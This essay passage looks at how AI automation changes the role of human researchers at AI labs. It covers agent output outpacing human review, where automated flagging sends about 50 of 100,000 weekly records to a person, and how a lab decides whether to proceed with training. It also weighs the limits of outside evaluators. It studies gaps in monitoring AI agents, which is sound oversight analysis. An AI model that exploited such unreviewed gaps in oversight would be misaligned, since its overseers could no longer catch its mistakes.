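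These results depend on how strongly the tasks bottleneck one another. Jones bases the strength in his main examples on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks about that strong in the median field. But that study compared people who worked together, not people and machines, and AI research may differ from the median field. Jones's model could help explain why Anthropic's staff feel 12 times as productive while the company's AI models improve only about twice as fast. Much of the time AI saves may be spent waiting for compute or for someone to make a decision.

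Jones gives every person the same productivity, but his formula shows how much a lab would gain from more productive people. At the start of the example, doubling people's productivity makes research about 1.5 times as fast. Once machines do all their own tasks instantly and at no cost, the same doubling makes research twice as fast. As AI takes over more tasks, the lab gains more from people who are good at the remaining ones, until AI does them all.

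The work AI leaves to people may not be work that today's researchers are good at. Someone who earned a high salary by inventing training methods could be no better than a colleague at deciding whether to believe an AI agent's results.

### Setting goals, judging results and deciding whether to proceed

Anthropic believes people's remaining advantage is in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But it doubts this will limit progress much. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic also suspects that AI will acquire research taste as it acquired other skills that once seemed beyond it.

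This argument is more convincing for capabilities than for alignment. If alignment needs a new theory, fixing whatever breaks won't provide one, and someone still has to notice when the agents are working on the wrong problem. Exceptional researchers could matter a great deal in that case. Other decisions depend less on researchers' ability. For example, whether a lab puts next month's compute into capabilities or safety depends mainly on what its leaders want.

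AI agents are starting to produce more results than any group of exceptional people can judge. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. An automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their work each week for further checks. About 50 of these reached a person, and even a very perceptive researcher can't notice problems in records they never see. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full-time if each record took ten minutes.

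The results depend on whether the automated system flags the right 50 records. An exceptional researcher could improve that system a lot, but the lab also needs routine ways to catch its mistakes, such as having people read a random sample of the records it didn't flag. Any careful person can do that if the lab gives them time.

Deciding whether to proceed depends even less on brilliance. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. He asked Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, and that the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and so is exempt from the 14-day wait.

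Hiring better researchers wouldn't answer either objection. A researcher who found something alarming on the thirteenth day would still need someone with authority to extend the wait, and that person would be under pressure to keep up with competitors. METR's staff had the skill to assess Anthropic's research and unusually good access to it, but Anthropic could remove evidence from what METR published, and METR had no power to stop a training run.

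An outside body with that power would need people who can understand what a lab shows them. They wouldn't have to be as good as the lab's best researchers if checking research is much easier than producing it, as Christiano believes. One reason to doubt this is that the ten researchers who scored the TASTE proposals at first agreed with one another little more often than chance. But they were judging which ideas were promising, and it should be easier to agree on whether a lab ran the tests it promised and what the model did in them.
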